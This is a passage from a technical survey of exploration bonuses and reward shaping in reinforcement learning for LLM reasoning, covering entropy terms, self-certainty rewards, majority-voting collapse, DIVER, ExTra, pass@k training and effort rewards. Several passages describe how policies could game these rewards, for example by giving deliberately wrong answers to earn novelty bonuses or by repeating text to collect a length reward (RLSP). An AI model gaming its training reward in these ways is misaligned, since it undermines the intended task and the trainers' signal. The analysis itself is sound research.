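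### Why entropy is not the same as perplexity

Entropy measures the policy's uncertainty before it picks a token, while the perplexity bonus depends on which token it picks. If the policy gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33 whichever it picks, but the negative log-probability is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one. If the likely token is a mistake, a perplexity bonus therefore gives the alternative a larger reward, while a reward based on entropy is the same for both.

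This difference is smaller on average than in any single rollout. The average of 0.11 and 2.30, weighted by how often the policy picks each token, is 0.33, which is the entropy. For a single choice of token, an uncapped perplexity bonus would on average push the policy in the same direction as an ordinary entropy bonus. In practice, the two bonuses behave differently because of the cap, the averaging over a whole response and GRPO's standardization.

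### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy in another way. They found that it was higher at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where the model checks its work. Solutions that the base model rarely produced also had higher entropy. Their method therefore adds a term to each token's advantage A:

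A_new = A + min(α·H/κ, |A|/κ)

H is the entropy at that token. With GRPO, α is 0.4 and κ is 2. If H is 1, an advantage of +0.71 becomes +0.91 and one of −1.41 becomes −1.21. The second part of the formula caps the addition at half the size of the advantage, so the advantage never changes sign. As with MERCI, the addition is zero when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

The trainer treats the entropy H as a constant when it computes the update, so no gradient flows through it. The entropy therefore only changes how strongly the update reinforces or penalizes the token that the policy picked. If gradients did flow through H, the update would also push the policy toward higher entropy, as an ordinary entropy bonus does.

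For most tokens, the limit of |A|/κ has no effect, and the added term depends only on the state. Like a potential, such a term cancels out of the average update. Any consistent effect must come from tokens where the limit applies, or from practical details of training such as clipping and large steps. A long partial response rarely occurs twice, so in practice the term may simply make the policy more confident in what it has sampled. This would fit the entropy results, which fell to 0.17 by step 2,000, compared with 0.34 for the baseline.

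With Qwen2.5-7B, the method raised GRPO's pass@1 on all four mathematics benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points. On AIME 2024, pass@256 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, though the base model reached 66.7%. On AIME 2025, the method scored 53.3%, slightly above the base model's 50.0%. Responses also became longer but not more repetitive.

Cheng and colleagues also trained a model with an ordinary entropy bonus. The model's entropy rose suddenly after step 1,500, a sign of unstable training. It scored lower on seven of eight measures but higher on AIME 2024 pass@1 (16.0% compared with 12.6%).

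Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) later found smaller gains in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, which compared the entropy term with GRPO on four models and six mathematics benchmarks. With the term, average accuracy was 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points higher on three models and 0.2 lower on the fourth. The entropy term was a baseline for their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully.

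Yeo and colleagues argue that uncertainty should count differently in right and wrong answers. They cut responses at points where the policy's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, was high or low, and had the policy complete each one 64 times. With Qwen3-4B-Base, correct responses were harder to repeat from high-entropy points, where 39.0% of completions succeeded, than from low-entropy points, where 57.8% did. Wrong responses were easier to correct from high-entropy points, with a success rate of 16.3% compared with 7.0% from low-entropy points.

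The EAPO method gives more of the reward to uncertain tokens in correct responses and more of the penalty to confident tokens in wrong ones. Its average accuracy was 6.5 and 7.2 points higher than GRPO's on two base models, and 2.0 and 1.0 points higher on two models that had already learned to reason. These gains are much larger than those from the entropy term, which suggests that the location of the uncertainty matters more than its total amount. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) likewise found that higher overall entropy was neither necessary nor sufficient for better training. The usual entropy average combines correct and wrong responses, as well as reasoning and formatting.

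### Rewarding confidence instead

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models with no verifier at all. Their method, Intuitor, replaces the outcome reward in GRPO with self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's token probabilities are from uniform:

self-certainty = −(1/(T·V)) · Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · πₜ(j))

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and πₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90-to-10 split 0.51, and a 99-to-1 split 1.61. Training therefore favors the responses in each group that the policy generated with the most confidence, nearly the reverse of a perplexity bonus.

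Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH and tested it on mathematics (the first two rows below) and on programming tasks (the last two).

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor, which trains without correct answers, came close to GRPO in mathematics and surpassed it in programming. Its scores also rose faster at first, reaching 81.1% on GSM8K after ten steps, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. Some of the gains probably came from learning to respond in the expected format. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote mostly repetitive nonsense before training and scored 0.2% on GSM8K, but reached 71.1% with Intuitor.

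Zhao and colleagues also found that self-certainty separated right from wrong answers better after training with Intuitor than after training with GRPO. This seems to conflict with the idea that rewarding confidence damages calibration, but later work suggests that the result depends on how long the model is trained.

### How long the gains from confidence last

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five rewards of this kind. One of them, majority voting, rewards the most common answer in the group. If three answers to the ticket problem are 54, 54 and 64, the two 54s earn the reward even though they are wrong. Early in training, majority voting matched or exceeded training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed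 after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Models rewarded for self-certainty or agreement with the majority vote declined most slowly. Rewarding the total probability of a response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

He et al. proved that majority voting drives the probability of the initial majority answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. They then trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding low entropy. For only three problems, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct. For the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

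Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. With majority voting, 32 or 128 problems gave stable training for 600 steps, but 512 or more led to collapse. Training on 32 problems improved benchmark scores even when almost all the initial majority answers were wrong. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, and found that the policy moved much less from its starting point.

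Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of dataset size. Some of a model's parameters push its answers to all problems in the same direction, for example toward a particular number. Every problem contributes to these shared parameters, while the parameters specific to one problem receive only a 1/N share of the training signal. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, and the shared push has more time to grow. In Ding's simplified model, collapse begins above roughly

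N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²·G)

problems, where δ is the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared effect, and G is larger when the model starts out less confident. Halving λ would roughly quadruple the safe number of problems. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. Ding also tried a bonus for varied answers across the batch. It stopped the model from giving one answer to everything, but another form of collapse followed and accuracy still suffered.

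### How both kinds of reward can help

*Exploration vs Exploitation* describes the apparent paradox that discouraging either exploration or exploitation can improve reasoning. It also finds that reducing entropy alone is not enough to raise accuracy. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a confidence reward is informative only if the base model already assigns useful probability to good solutions and its confidence correlates with correctness.

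These conditions could reconcile the two findings. If correct answers are usually the more confident ones, rewarding confidence makes them more likely even without a verifier. But the reward also strengthens confident mistakes, and nothing in training corrects them. CDE keeps the verifier to identify correct answers, so it can favor unfamiliar correct answers instead of confident ones. The timing is also consistent with this explanation, since Intuitor gains most quickly at the start, while CDE starts slowly and works best when the trainer later removes the bonus.

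The explanation is untested because the Intuitor and CDE experiments used different models and only CDE had a verifier. A direct test would train the same model twice with a verifier, adding the same uncertainty term as a bonus in one run and as a penalty in the other, and track the AUC. If the explanation is right, the penalty should help while the AUC is high and start to hurt as the AUC approaches 0.5.

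## Experiments that reward different answers to the same question

Judging whether two chains of reasoning are alike is hard, so Song and colleagues gave bonuses for unfamiliar final answers, which are easy to compare, and ignored the wording of the reasoning. This is practical because each question gets few enough different answers to count.

### Counting answers

The basic bonus for an answer is

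b = min{1, √(1/N)}

where N is the number of times the policy has given that answer to that question during training. This is the usual visit-count bonus, applied to answers instead of states. The trainer multiplies it by 0.1 for Llama or 0.2 for Qwen and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. In a group of eight with one correct answer, each wrong answer has an outcome advantage of −0.38, so even a completely new wrong answer stays negative. If all eight are wrong, the bonus is the only signal.

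A policy could collect this bonus without exploring. After correctly adding 36 and 28, it could report 65, then 66, then 67, and each new number would earn the full bonus. To prevent this, the trainer masks the final answer, leaving its tokens out of the update, so the bonus can change only the reasoning that comes before it. The policy could still earn the bonus by introducing mistakes into that reasoning.

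With this bonus, the models solved more of their training questions than with plain GRPO, and the improvement was larger on the harder questions. Test results were less consistent, and only Llama trained on the easy set clearly improved. This fits Song and colleagues' suspicion that returning to answers already marked wrong is harmful.

### Making repeated answers costly

Two variants subtract a baseline so that overused answers get a negative bonus. UCB-Mean subtracts the average bonus of the other answers in the group, but the result can still favor an answer that the policy has tried many times. Suppose the wrong answer 54 has appeared 100 times and the wrong answer 50 has appeared 400 times, which gives them bonuses of 0.1 and 0.05. In a group with one 54 and seven 50s, 54 gets a positive bonus of 0.05 after the subtraction.

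UCB-Con subtracts a constant instead. With a constant of 0.5, an answer's bonus is positive for its first three visits, zero on the fourth, and negative after that, reaching −0.4 by the hundredth. On the easy training set, Song and colleagues used a constant of 1, so the bonus was never positive and was negative for every repeated answer.

Both variants drop the bonus when every answer in a group is correct. The outcome advantages are then all zero, so the bonus alone would determine the advantages. Since the correct answer has usually appeared many times by then, UCB-Con would penalize all eight responses and train the policy away from the right answer.

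Subtracting a constant from every response's reward leaves the average update unchanged, for the same reason that a potential does. But if the trainer subtracts it only when at least one answer is wrong, the constant no longer cancels and, on average, works like a small extra reward for getting the whole group right. Part of UCB-Con's benefit may therefore have little to do with exploration.

### Variety over time and variety within a batch

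A bonus based on visit counts over all of training encourages the policy to try answers it has rarely given before, but doesn't require it to give different answers at any one time. Song and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the policy fills each batch with copies of its least-visited answer. It might answer 54 eight times in one epoch and 58 eight times in the next. The policy would explore steadily over training, but eight attempts at a test question would be no better than one.

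Their alternative is to penalize repetition within the current group of n answers:

b = −(number of other responses with the same answer) / n

If five of eight responses end in 54, each gets −4/8, or −0.5, while an answer that appears once gets 0. This method, called Batch, has the opposite weakness. A model could repeat the same eight distinct wrong answers in every epoch without being penalized or finding the right one. Song and colleagues also tried a bonus of 1 for each unique answer instead of a penalty, but it made no meaningful difference.

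Batch increased variety where the policy was unsure. On unsolved questions, it gave an average of 5.39 distinct answers in eight samples, compared with 4.81 for GRPO and 4.86 for UCB-Con. On solved questions, all three gave about 2.3. Over the course of training, however, UCB-Con solved more questions and tried more answers in total than Batch.

Song and colleagues tested each method with two models and two training sets, using three random seeds. The table shows each method's test score, averaged over the four combinations of model and training set, at the best point in training and at the end.

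| Method | pass@1, best | pass@1, final | pass@32, best | pass@32, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.9% | 29.8% | 55.0% | 48.3% |
| Basic bonus | 30.7% | 30.1% | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| UCB-Mean | 31.4% | 31.2% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| UCB-Con | 32.5% | 32.0% | 55.0% | 49.4% |
| Batch | 31.8% | 31.5% | 54.9% | 51.0% |

None of the methods noticeably raised the best pass@32. The differences appeared later, when GRPO lost nearly 7 points and Batch lost about 4. The bonuses therefore seem to slow the loss of variety more than they extend what the model can solve. Stopping GRPO at the right moment would give the same pass@32, though UCB-Con would still have the better pass@1.

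Another experiment used only the 996 questions that Llama had failed in all 512 attempts before training. The model solved more of these with the bonuses than with GRPO, by a wider margin than on the other sets. But training on them didn't meaningfully improve test results with any of the methods.

### DIVER: different solutions with the same answer

Counting answers cannot distinguish between the two correct solutions to the ticket problem, because both end in 64. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVER, which compares the solutions themselves. It measures how much a response differs from the rest of its group in two ways. Textual diversity is 1 minus the average BLEU score, a standard measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Equational diversity is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no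 other response.

Suppose two rollouts calculate 3 × 12 = 36, 4 × 7 = 28 and 36 + 28 = 64, and a third calculates 7 × 7 = 49, 3 × 5 = 15 and 49 + 15 = 64. The first two have an equational diversity of 0 and the third has 1. The measure is crude because software extracts the formulas as text and would probably treat 28 + 36 = 64 as different from 36 + 28 = 64. The software also missed 8 of 95 formulas in a small check.

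Before adding any bonus, Hu and colleagues tested whether training on varied responses helps. They generated 16 responses per question and trained one model on the eight most varied and another on the eight least varied. The first scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. Both models used the same number of responses, so this is fairly direct evidence that variety helps.

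DIVER then adds a diversity bonus to the outcome reward, with three safeguards. It caps the diversity score at 0.65, multiplies it by a weight that starts at 0.1 and falls during training, and adds it only for correct answers. A correct response therefore receives a reward between 1 and 1.065. The bonus changes the advantages only slightly when a group contains both right and wrong answers, but when every answer is right, GRPO's standardization makes it as influential as an ordinary reward, as it does with RepExp.

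### Whether DIVER preserves the best policy

Hu and colleagues say that DIVER leaves the best policies unchanged, because they derive its bonus from potential-based shaping. The reward for each token is γd(s′) − d(s), where d is the diversity of the text so far. Over a response of T tokens, these terms telescope to

γᵀ · (diversity of the finished response)

since the question itself has a diversity of zero.

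The guarantee doesn't hold for DIVER, because it requires the final potential to be zero when responses can end in different texts, and DIVER's final potential isn't zero. If it were, every response would receive a total bonus of zero and the method would have no effect. The diversity of a response also depends on the other responses in the group, so it isn't a fixed function of the state.

A policy that always solves the ticket problem in the obvious way is always correct, so no policy can earn a higher outcome reward. With DIVER's bonus, a policy that alternates between the two correct solutions earns more, so the first policy is no longer optimal. The bonus is meant to encourage this change, but it isn't policy-invariant because it changes which policies are optimal.

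The safeguards do provide weaker protection, since no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one, but the bonus can still favor a slightly less accurate policy. Before standardization, a policy that is right 95% of the time and always earns the maximum bonus gets an average reward of 1.01, while one that is always right in the same way gets 1.00.

Hu and colleagues ran an ablation to test restricting the diversity bonus to correct answers. When they gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, test accuracy dropped sharply and responses became extremely long, because long responses received larger bonuses. Adding a length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. Changing the bonus's weight then made little difference, so the restriction seems to be the most important safeguard.

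### Results with DIVER

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DIVER and three other methods. These were a GRPO baseline that included DAPO's adjustment for unlikely tokens, Entropy-RL, which is the covariance method of Cui and colleagues, and pass@k training, which rewards success within several attempts. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Textual diversity | Equational diversity | pass@1 | pass@8 |
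|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | 0.702 | 0.477 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| GRPO with DAPO's adjustment | 0.805 | 0.575 | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| Entropy-RL | 0.549 | 0.294 | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Pass@k training | 0.441 | 0.200 | 41.5% | 56.3% |

DIVER had the best scores, but the GRPO baseline produced more varied responses by both measures, so more variety is not always better. DIVER's advantage may come from rewarding differences only among correct solutions.

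The improvement held when the models had many attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, DIVER solved 26 of 30 problems within 1,024 attempts, compared with 24 for the base model and 23 for the GRPO baseline. Training took only about 5% longer than with GRPO, because comparing word sequences and formulas doesn't require running another language model.

### ExTra: distance from earlier correct solutions

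DIVER compares a response only with others in its group. *ExTra* also remembers up to six recent correct responses to each question. A small separate model converts each response into an embedding, and the bonus for a correct response is

1 − (highest cosine similarity to another correct response)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A closest match with a similarity of 0.95 gives a bonus of 0.05, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gives a bonus of 0.4. Because only the closest match counts, a near-copy of one earlier solution gets almost no bonus even if it differs from all the others.

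Like IMAGINE, ExTra adds the bonus after standardizing, so the bonus can't lower an advantage. ExTra can therefore keep the bonus when every answer in a group is right, whereas Song and colleagues had to drop theirs. Correct solutions get a small positive signal if they are familiar and a larger one if they are not.

When every answer is wrong, the novelty bonus is zero, and ExTra instead selects the partial solution with the lowest average entropy from the failed attempts and has the policy continue from it in a later batch. Some partial solution must have at least an average chance of success, so the difficulty is finding it. In a test with 600 partial solutions, the correlation between entropy and success rate within each problem was only −0.23, though this was the strongest of 21 measures, including several that used the correct answer.

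For Qwen3-1.7B, the novelty bonus alone accounted for most of the improvement.

| Method | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Continuing partial solutions only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

On Nemotron-1.5B, the full method's gains over GRPO were smaller, at 1.0 point for pass@1 and 2.6 points for pass@16. Multiplying the bonus by five lowered Qwen's scores to 41.6% and 60.9%, well below plain GRPO.

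*ExTra* also compared ways of measuring novelty. Replacing embeddings with a count of new four-word sequences lowered pass@1 by 1.0 point and pass@16 by 5.0, probably because new wording often expresses the same solution. However, computing embeddings added about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with about 37 for word sequences.

### Pass@k training as an implicit bonus

Another approach is to train directly for success within k attempts, without measuring novelty at all. Differentiating the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, with respect to the success rate p gives the weight of a question in the update:

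k(1 − p)^(k−1)

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) interprets the weight in this formula as k times the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, since a correct answer adds nothing if another attempt has already succeeded.

| Success rate p | Weight with k = 2 | Weight with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.0000008 |

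Ordinary training gives every question a weight of 1. With k = 8, questions that the policy solves less than about 26% of the time get a weight above 1, and those it usually solves get a weight close to 0.

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* that the pass@k objective encourages exploration because a good policy would produce k candidates that differ from each other. This is only partly right. The attempts are independent, so the objective for a single question depends only on p, the probability that an attempt is correct. Two policies with the same p do equally well, whether their wrong answers are all different or all the same. The objective does, however, almost stop training on questions that the policy already solves, where research on overtraining found the most damage to variety.

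In the simplest version, the trainer divides the responses into sets of k and gives every response in a set a reward of 1 if any of them is correct, and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer can then earn credit by being in the same set as a right one, a problem that *RSPO* (2025) calls hitchhiking. Chen and colleagues reduce the resulting noise by averaging over every possible set. With eight responses and k = 4, a single correct answer gets an advantage of +1.00 and each wrong one gets −0.14. If four are correct, the advantages shrink to +0.12 and −0.12, and if five or more are correct, they are zero.

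Other versions discard even more. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyzes an earlier one in which a response gets an update only if it is the only correct one in its group. With k = 8, 38% of groups have exactly one correct response when the success rate is 10%, but only 3% do when it is 50%.

Chen and colleagues found that pass@k kept improving during pass@k training, while pass@1 stayed the same or rose. Later results are mixed. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, pass@k training gave the least varied responses of the four methods. Its average pass@32 was 65.7%, below the GRPO baseline's 67.6%. They tested it as a competitor to DIVER, so they may not have found its best settings.

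### Why pass@k training can lower pass@1

Training for pass@k sometimes lowers pass@1, even though raising the probability of a correct answer to any single question improves both. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute this to all questions sharing the same model weights. An update that helps with one question can hurt another, and pass@k training gives hard questions more influence. If updates for hard questions tend to hurt easy ones, overall pass@1 can fall even as accuracy on hard questions improves.

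Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct was trained for pass@8 in five separate runs. After 500 steps, pass@8 had risen from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine similarity between the updates that would most improve each score fell from 0.03 at the start to −0.25 at the end, so by then the two goals partly conflicted.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Chen and colleagues. The theory predicts a conflict only when hard questions interfere with easy ones, and whether they do can depend on the model and the training questions. When they do, a larger k makes a conflict more likely because it shifts more weight to the hard questions.

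### Better estimates for max@k

Max@k extends the same idea to rewards with more than two possible values by training for the highest reward among k attempts. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of calculating the advantage for it. An existing method, PKPO, measures how much a response improves on the best of k − 1 others. This is never negative, so each response is either reinforced or gets no update. The updates are correct on average but individually noisy.

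Their method, MaxPO, subtracts a baseline to remove this noise. The result is equivalent to the average best reward in sets that contain the response minus the average in sets that don't. The advantages in each group then add up to zero. Chen and colleagues derive their formula differently, but it is the same apart from its scaling.

On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MaxPO reduced the estimated noise in updates by 77.4% compared with PKPO. It also raised average pass@256 by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts, but MaxPO did better when they had many.

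Takashiro and colleagues trained with k = 2 but tested with up to 256 attempts on every benchmark. With k = 2, a question that the policy solves 90% of the time keeps a fifth of its usual weight, while with k = 8 it keeps almost none. A mild shift toward hard questions can therefore be enough to improve results with many attempts, and by Barakat and colleagues' reasoning it should pose less risk to pass@1.

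## Experiments that combine step-level rewards with exploration

An exploration bonus can favor an unusual solution without identifying which of its steps were good. A process reward scores each step, but it doesn't encourage exploring other approaches when the usual one already scores well. Several groups have therefore combined rewards for individual steps, or for the reasoning as a whole, with the outcome reward. The same scores can favor a right answer or a wrong one, depending on how the rewards are combined.

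### What each signal supplies

Suppose a solution to the ticket problem begins by pricing all seven people as children, which comes to 49 dollars. A good PRM gives this step a high score because the calculation is correct and useful. The exploration bonus is also high if the policy rarely starts this way. If the solution began by multiplying the two ticket prices, the bonus might be just as high, but a good PRM would give the step a low score.

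Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish PRMs that judge whether a step is correct from PRMs that estimate how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. Restating the question, for example, is correct but makes no progress. They report that PRMs are often better than outcome-level models at choosing among finished solutions, provided the step scores are reliable. In reinforcement learning the advantage is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better because step scores are noisier. This is a good reason to keep the verifier and add the other signals to it.

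### One problem, four combinations

Suppose the policy attempts the ticket problem twice. In the lucky rollout, two multiplication errors cancel and the answer is right. In the unusual rollout, the policy charges everyone the child price and calculates correctly until the last step, where it makes a mistake.

| Lucky rollout | Process reward | Bonus | Unusual rollout | Process reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
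| 3 × 12 = 34 | 0 | 0.1 | 7 × 7 = 49 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 7 = 30 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 34 + 30 = 64 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 49 + 15 = 54 | 0 | 0.2 |

For the lucky rollout, the process rewards and bonuses add up to 0.6, and the outcome reward is 1. For the unusual rollout, the process rewards and bonuses add up to 1.8, and the outcome reward is 0. There are four common ways to combine these numbers.

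| Combination | Lucky rollout (right answer) | Unusual rollout (wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Extra rewards only if the answer is right | 1.6 | 0 |
| Difference of potentials, zero at the end | 1 | 0 |
| Extra rewards added after standardizing | +1.6 | +0.8 |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong answer first, with 1.8 against 1.6 for the correct one. Halving the weights of the extra rewards would reverse the order, with 0.9 for the wrong answer and 1.3 for the correct one. GRPO would also turn the small gap between 1.6 and 1.8 into advantages of −1 and +1, because standardizing any two different numbers gives −1 and +1. *BalCapRL* (2026), which concerns image captions, assumes at least three rollouts per group for this reason.

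Giving the extra rewards only when the answer is right restores the order, but the unusual rollout then gets no credit for its two sound steps.

A trainer can use a difference of potentials by defining the potential as the sum of the extra rewards so far and resetting it to zero at the end. The three steps of the unusual rollout then earn 0.8, 0.8 and −1.6, which sum to zero. Without the reset, the totals would be 1.6 and 1.8, the same as with the weighted sum. If the potential is reset, it can affect training only when the trainer gives each step its own reward.

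The last row contains advantages instead of rewards. The outcome advantages are +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one, and adding the extra rewards afterwards makes them +1.6 and +0.8. The right answer still has the higher advantage, but both are positive, so training would make the wrong answer more likely too. MERCI caps each addition at half the size of the outcome advantage, which would give +1.5 and −0.5 here.

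The lucky rollout may not always deserve the higher reward. Its arithmetic is worse, and training on outcomes alone would reinforce both of its errors. Ideally, training would encourage the first two steps of the unusual rollout and discourage the last, but this requires reliable step scores.

### RLSP: a weighted sum with a reward for effort

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, introduced Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play (RLSP). It trains with PPO on a weighted sum:

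reward = 0.8 · outcome reward + 0.2 · exploration reward

They tried two exploration rewards. The simpler one is −C divided by the number of tokens, where C is a constant, so longer responses earn more. If C is 500, lengthening a response from 500 to 1,000 tokens raises the total reward by 0.1, and lengthening it to 2,000 adds another 0.05. The other is a score from GPT-4o for creativity and effort, regardless of whether the answer is right. Neither compares a response with what the policy has tried before. Both reward habits that should help the policy search, such as considering alternatives, rather than unfamiliarity itself.

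Ye and colleagues' version of PPO penalizes drift from the original model at every token, so a long response usually loses more reward than a short one. They reward length to offset this. In many cases, however, the policy learned to earn the length reward by repeating itself, so they also tried GPT-4o as a judge.

One set of experiments isolates the effect of the exploration reward. When Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with outcome rewards alone, its responses showed no sign of searching. With the length reward, the responses became longer, as expected, and the model also began to check its work and go back to correct mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses in mathematics even without the length reward, but needed it in programming. These comparisons cover response length and include examples of the reasoning, but don't measure accuracy.

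The accuracy experiments don't isolate the effect of the exploration reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 50.6% to 73.4% on MATH-500, but fine-tuning on long solutions from another model had already raised its score to 70.2% before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was trained on 918 older AIME problems without the fine-tuning step. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 23.3%, or from 4 to 7 of the 30 problems, and its MATH-500 score rose from 81.6% to 83.2%. Neither comparison includes a model trained with outcome rewards alone, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for all the improvement during that stage.

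Ye and colleagues also compared RLSP with majority voting. Using about 16 samples per question, and roughly as many total tokens as the RLSP model, the original Llama model reached 61.8% on MATH-500. But the RLSP model was fine-tuned, so this comparison also changes several things at once.

### LexiHorizon: a capped bonus for search effort

A safer way to reward effort is to require a useful answer first. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, did this for an agent that answers questions by searching the web. The agent may have to rephrase a query many times, because a search engine can miss the right page when a name or keyword differs slightly. Another language model grades the final answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer reward is 0.9 times the grade. The agent then receives

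effort bonus = min(0.005 · N, 0.15) · answer reward

where N is the number of tool calls, such as searches or page views. For a fully correct answer, the bonus is 0.045 after 10 calls and reaches its maximum of 0.135 after 30. A wrong answer earns no bonus however long the agent searches. The cap also prevents effort from outweighing quality. An answer with a grade of 0.75 can earn at most 0.78 in total, less than the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with no tool calls. (Separate penalties for repetition and formatting errors can lower these totals.)

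The cap is less protective after standardization, which LexiHorizon applies to groups of 16 attempts. If all 16 are fully correct and incur no penalties, training favors those with more tool calls, up to 30, even on an easy question.

Nong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on three search benchmarks. They also tested two versions of the system, each with one component changed. The full system has a context window of about 128,000 tokens, in which it keeps all of the agent's reasoning but only the five most recent tool results.

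| Agent | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| LexiHorizon | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| LexiHorizon, keeping all tool results | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| LexiHorizon, half the context | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

Every trained version received the effort bonus, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed. It wasn't enough by itself to improve on the untrained model, since both ablations did worse than that model on all three benchmarks. The full agent averaged 54.9 tool calls per question, compared with 29.5 for the version that kept all tool results. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so it can't directly explain the calls beyond that.

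### A reward for good reasoning among correct answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, used a similar condition to reward the quality of reasoning. Their Thinking Reward Model (TRM) gives one score to a whole chain of reasoning. To train it, they collected 103,000 pairs of solutions in which both answers were correct, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 decide which had better reasoning. The criteria were whether the overall structure and the individual steps were sound, relevant and free of unnecessary repetition. The reward is

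reward = outcome reward · (0.8 + 0.2 · σ(t))

where t is the TRM's score and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

They trained three models with and without the TRM. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and five benchmarks of science and general reasoning.

| Model | Math, outcome reward only | Math, with TRM | Science and general, outcome reward only | Science and general, with TRM |
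|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.5% | 35.7% | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.0% | 46.0% | 27.9% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.4% | 24.2% | 27.9% | 31.8% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the added reward much better than the comparisons for RLSP and LexiHorizon do. The gains are modest but consistent, and training Qwen2.5-Math-7B took only about 11% more computing time. The TRM also beat ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, an existing PRM, by 1.0 to 2.4 points on these averages when both used the same formula.

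However, the experiment tests a reward for quality, not exploration. The TRM penalizes unnecessary branches and repeated checks, which RLSP's length reward could encourage. Like DIVER's bonus, the TRM may still help preserve a training signal on questions the policy always gets right.

### Whether the thinking reward preserves the best policies

Zhang and colleagues say that the TRM reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. Their proof defines the potential of a partial response as its TRM score if the final answer turns out to be correct, and 0 otherwise. The reward for each token is the change in this potential. Over a response of T tokens, these changes telescope to

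γᵀ · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) · (TRM score of the finished response)

since they set the score of the question itself to zero. All the step terms therefore collapse into one bonus on the final response, and the trainer never has to score a partial one.

This proof has the same gap as the one for DIVER. The shaping theorem requires the final potential to be zero, but here it is the bonus. The potential also depends on whether the answer will be correct, which usually isn't determined when the response is half finished.

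As with DIVER, the combined reward can therefore favor a slightly less accurate policy whose reasoning scores higher, although no wrong response can receive a higher reward than a correct one.

### Progress under a separate prover

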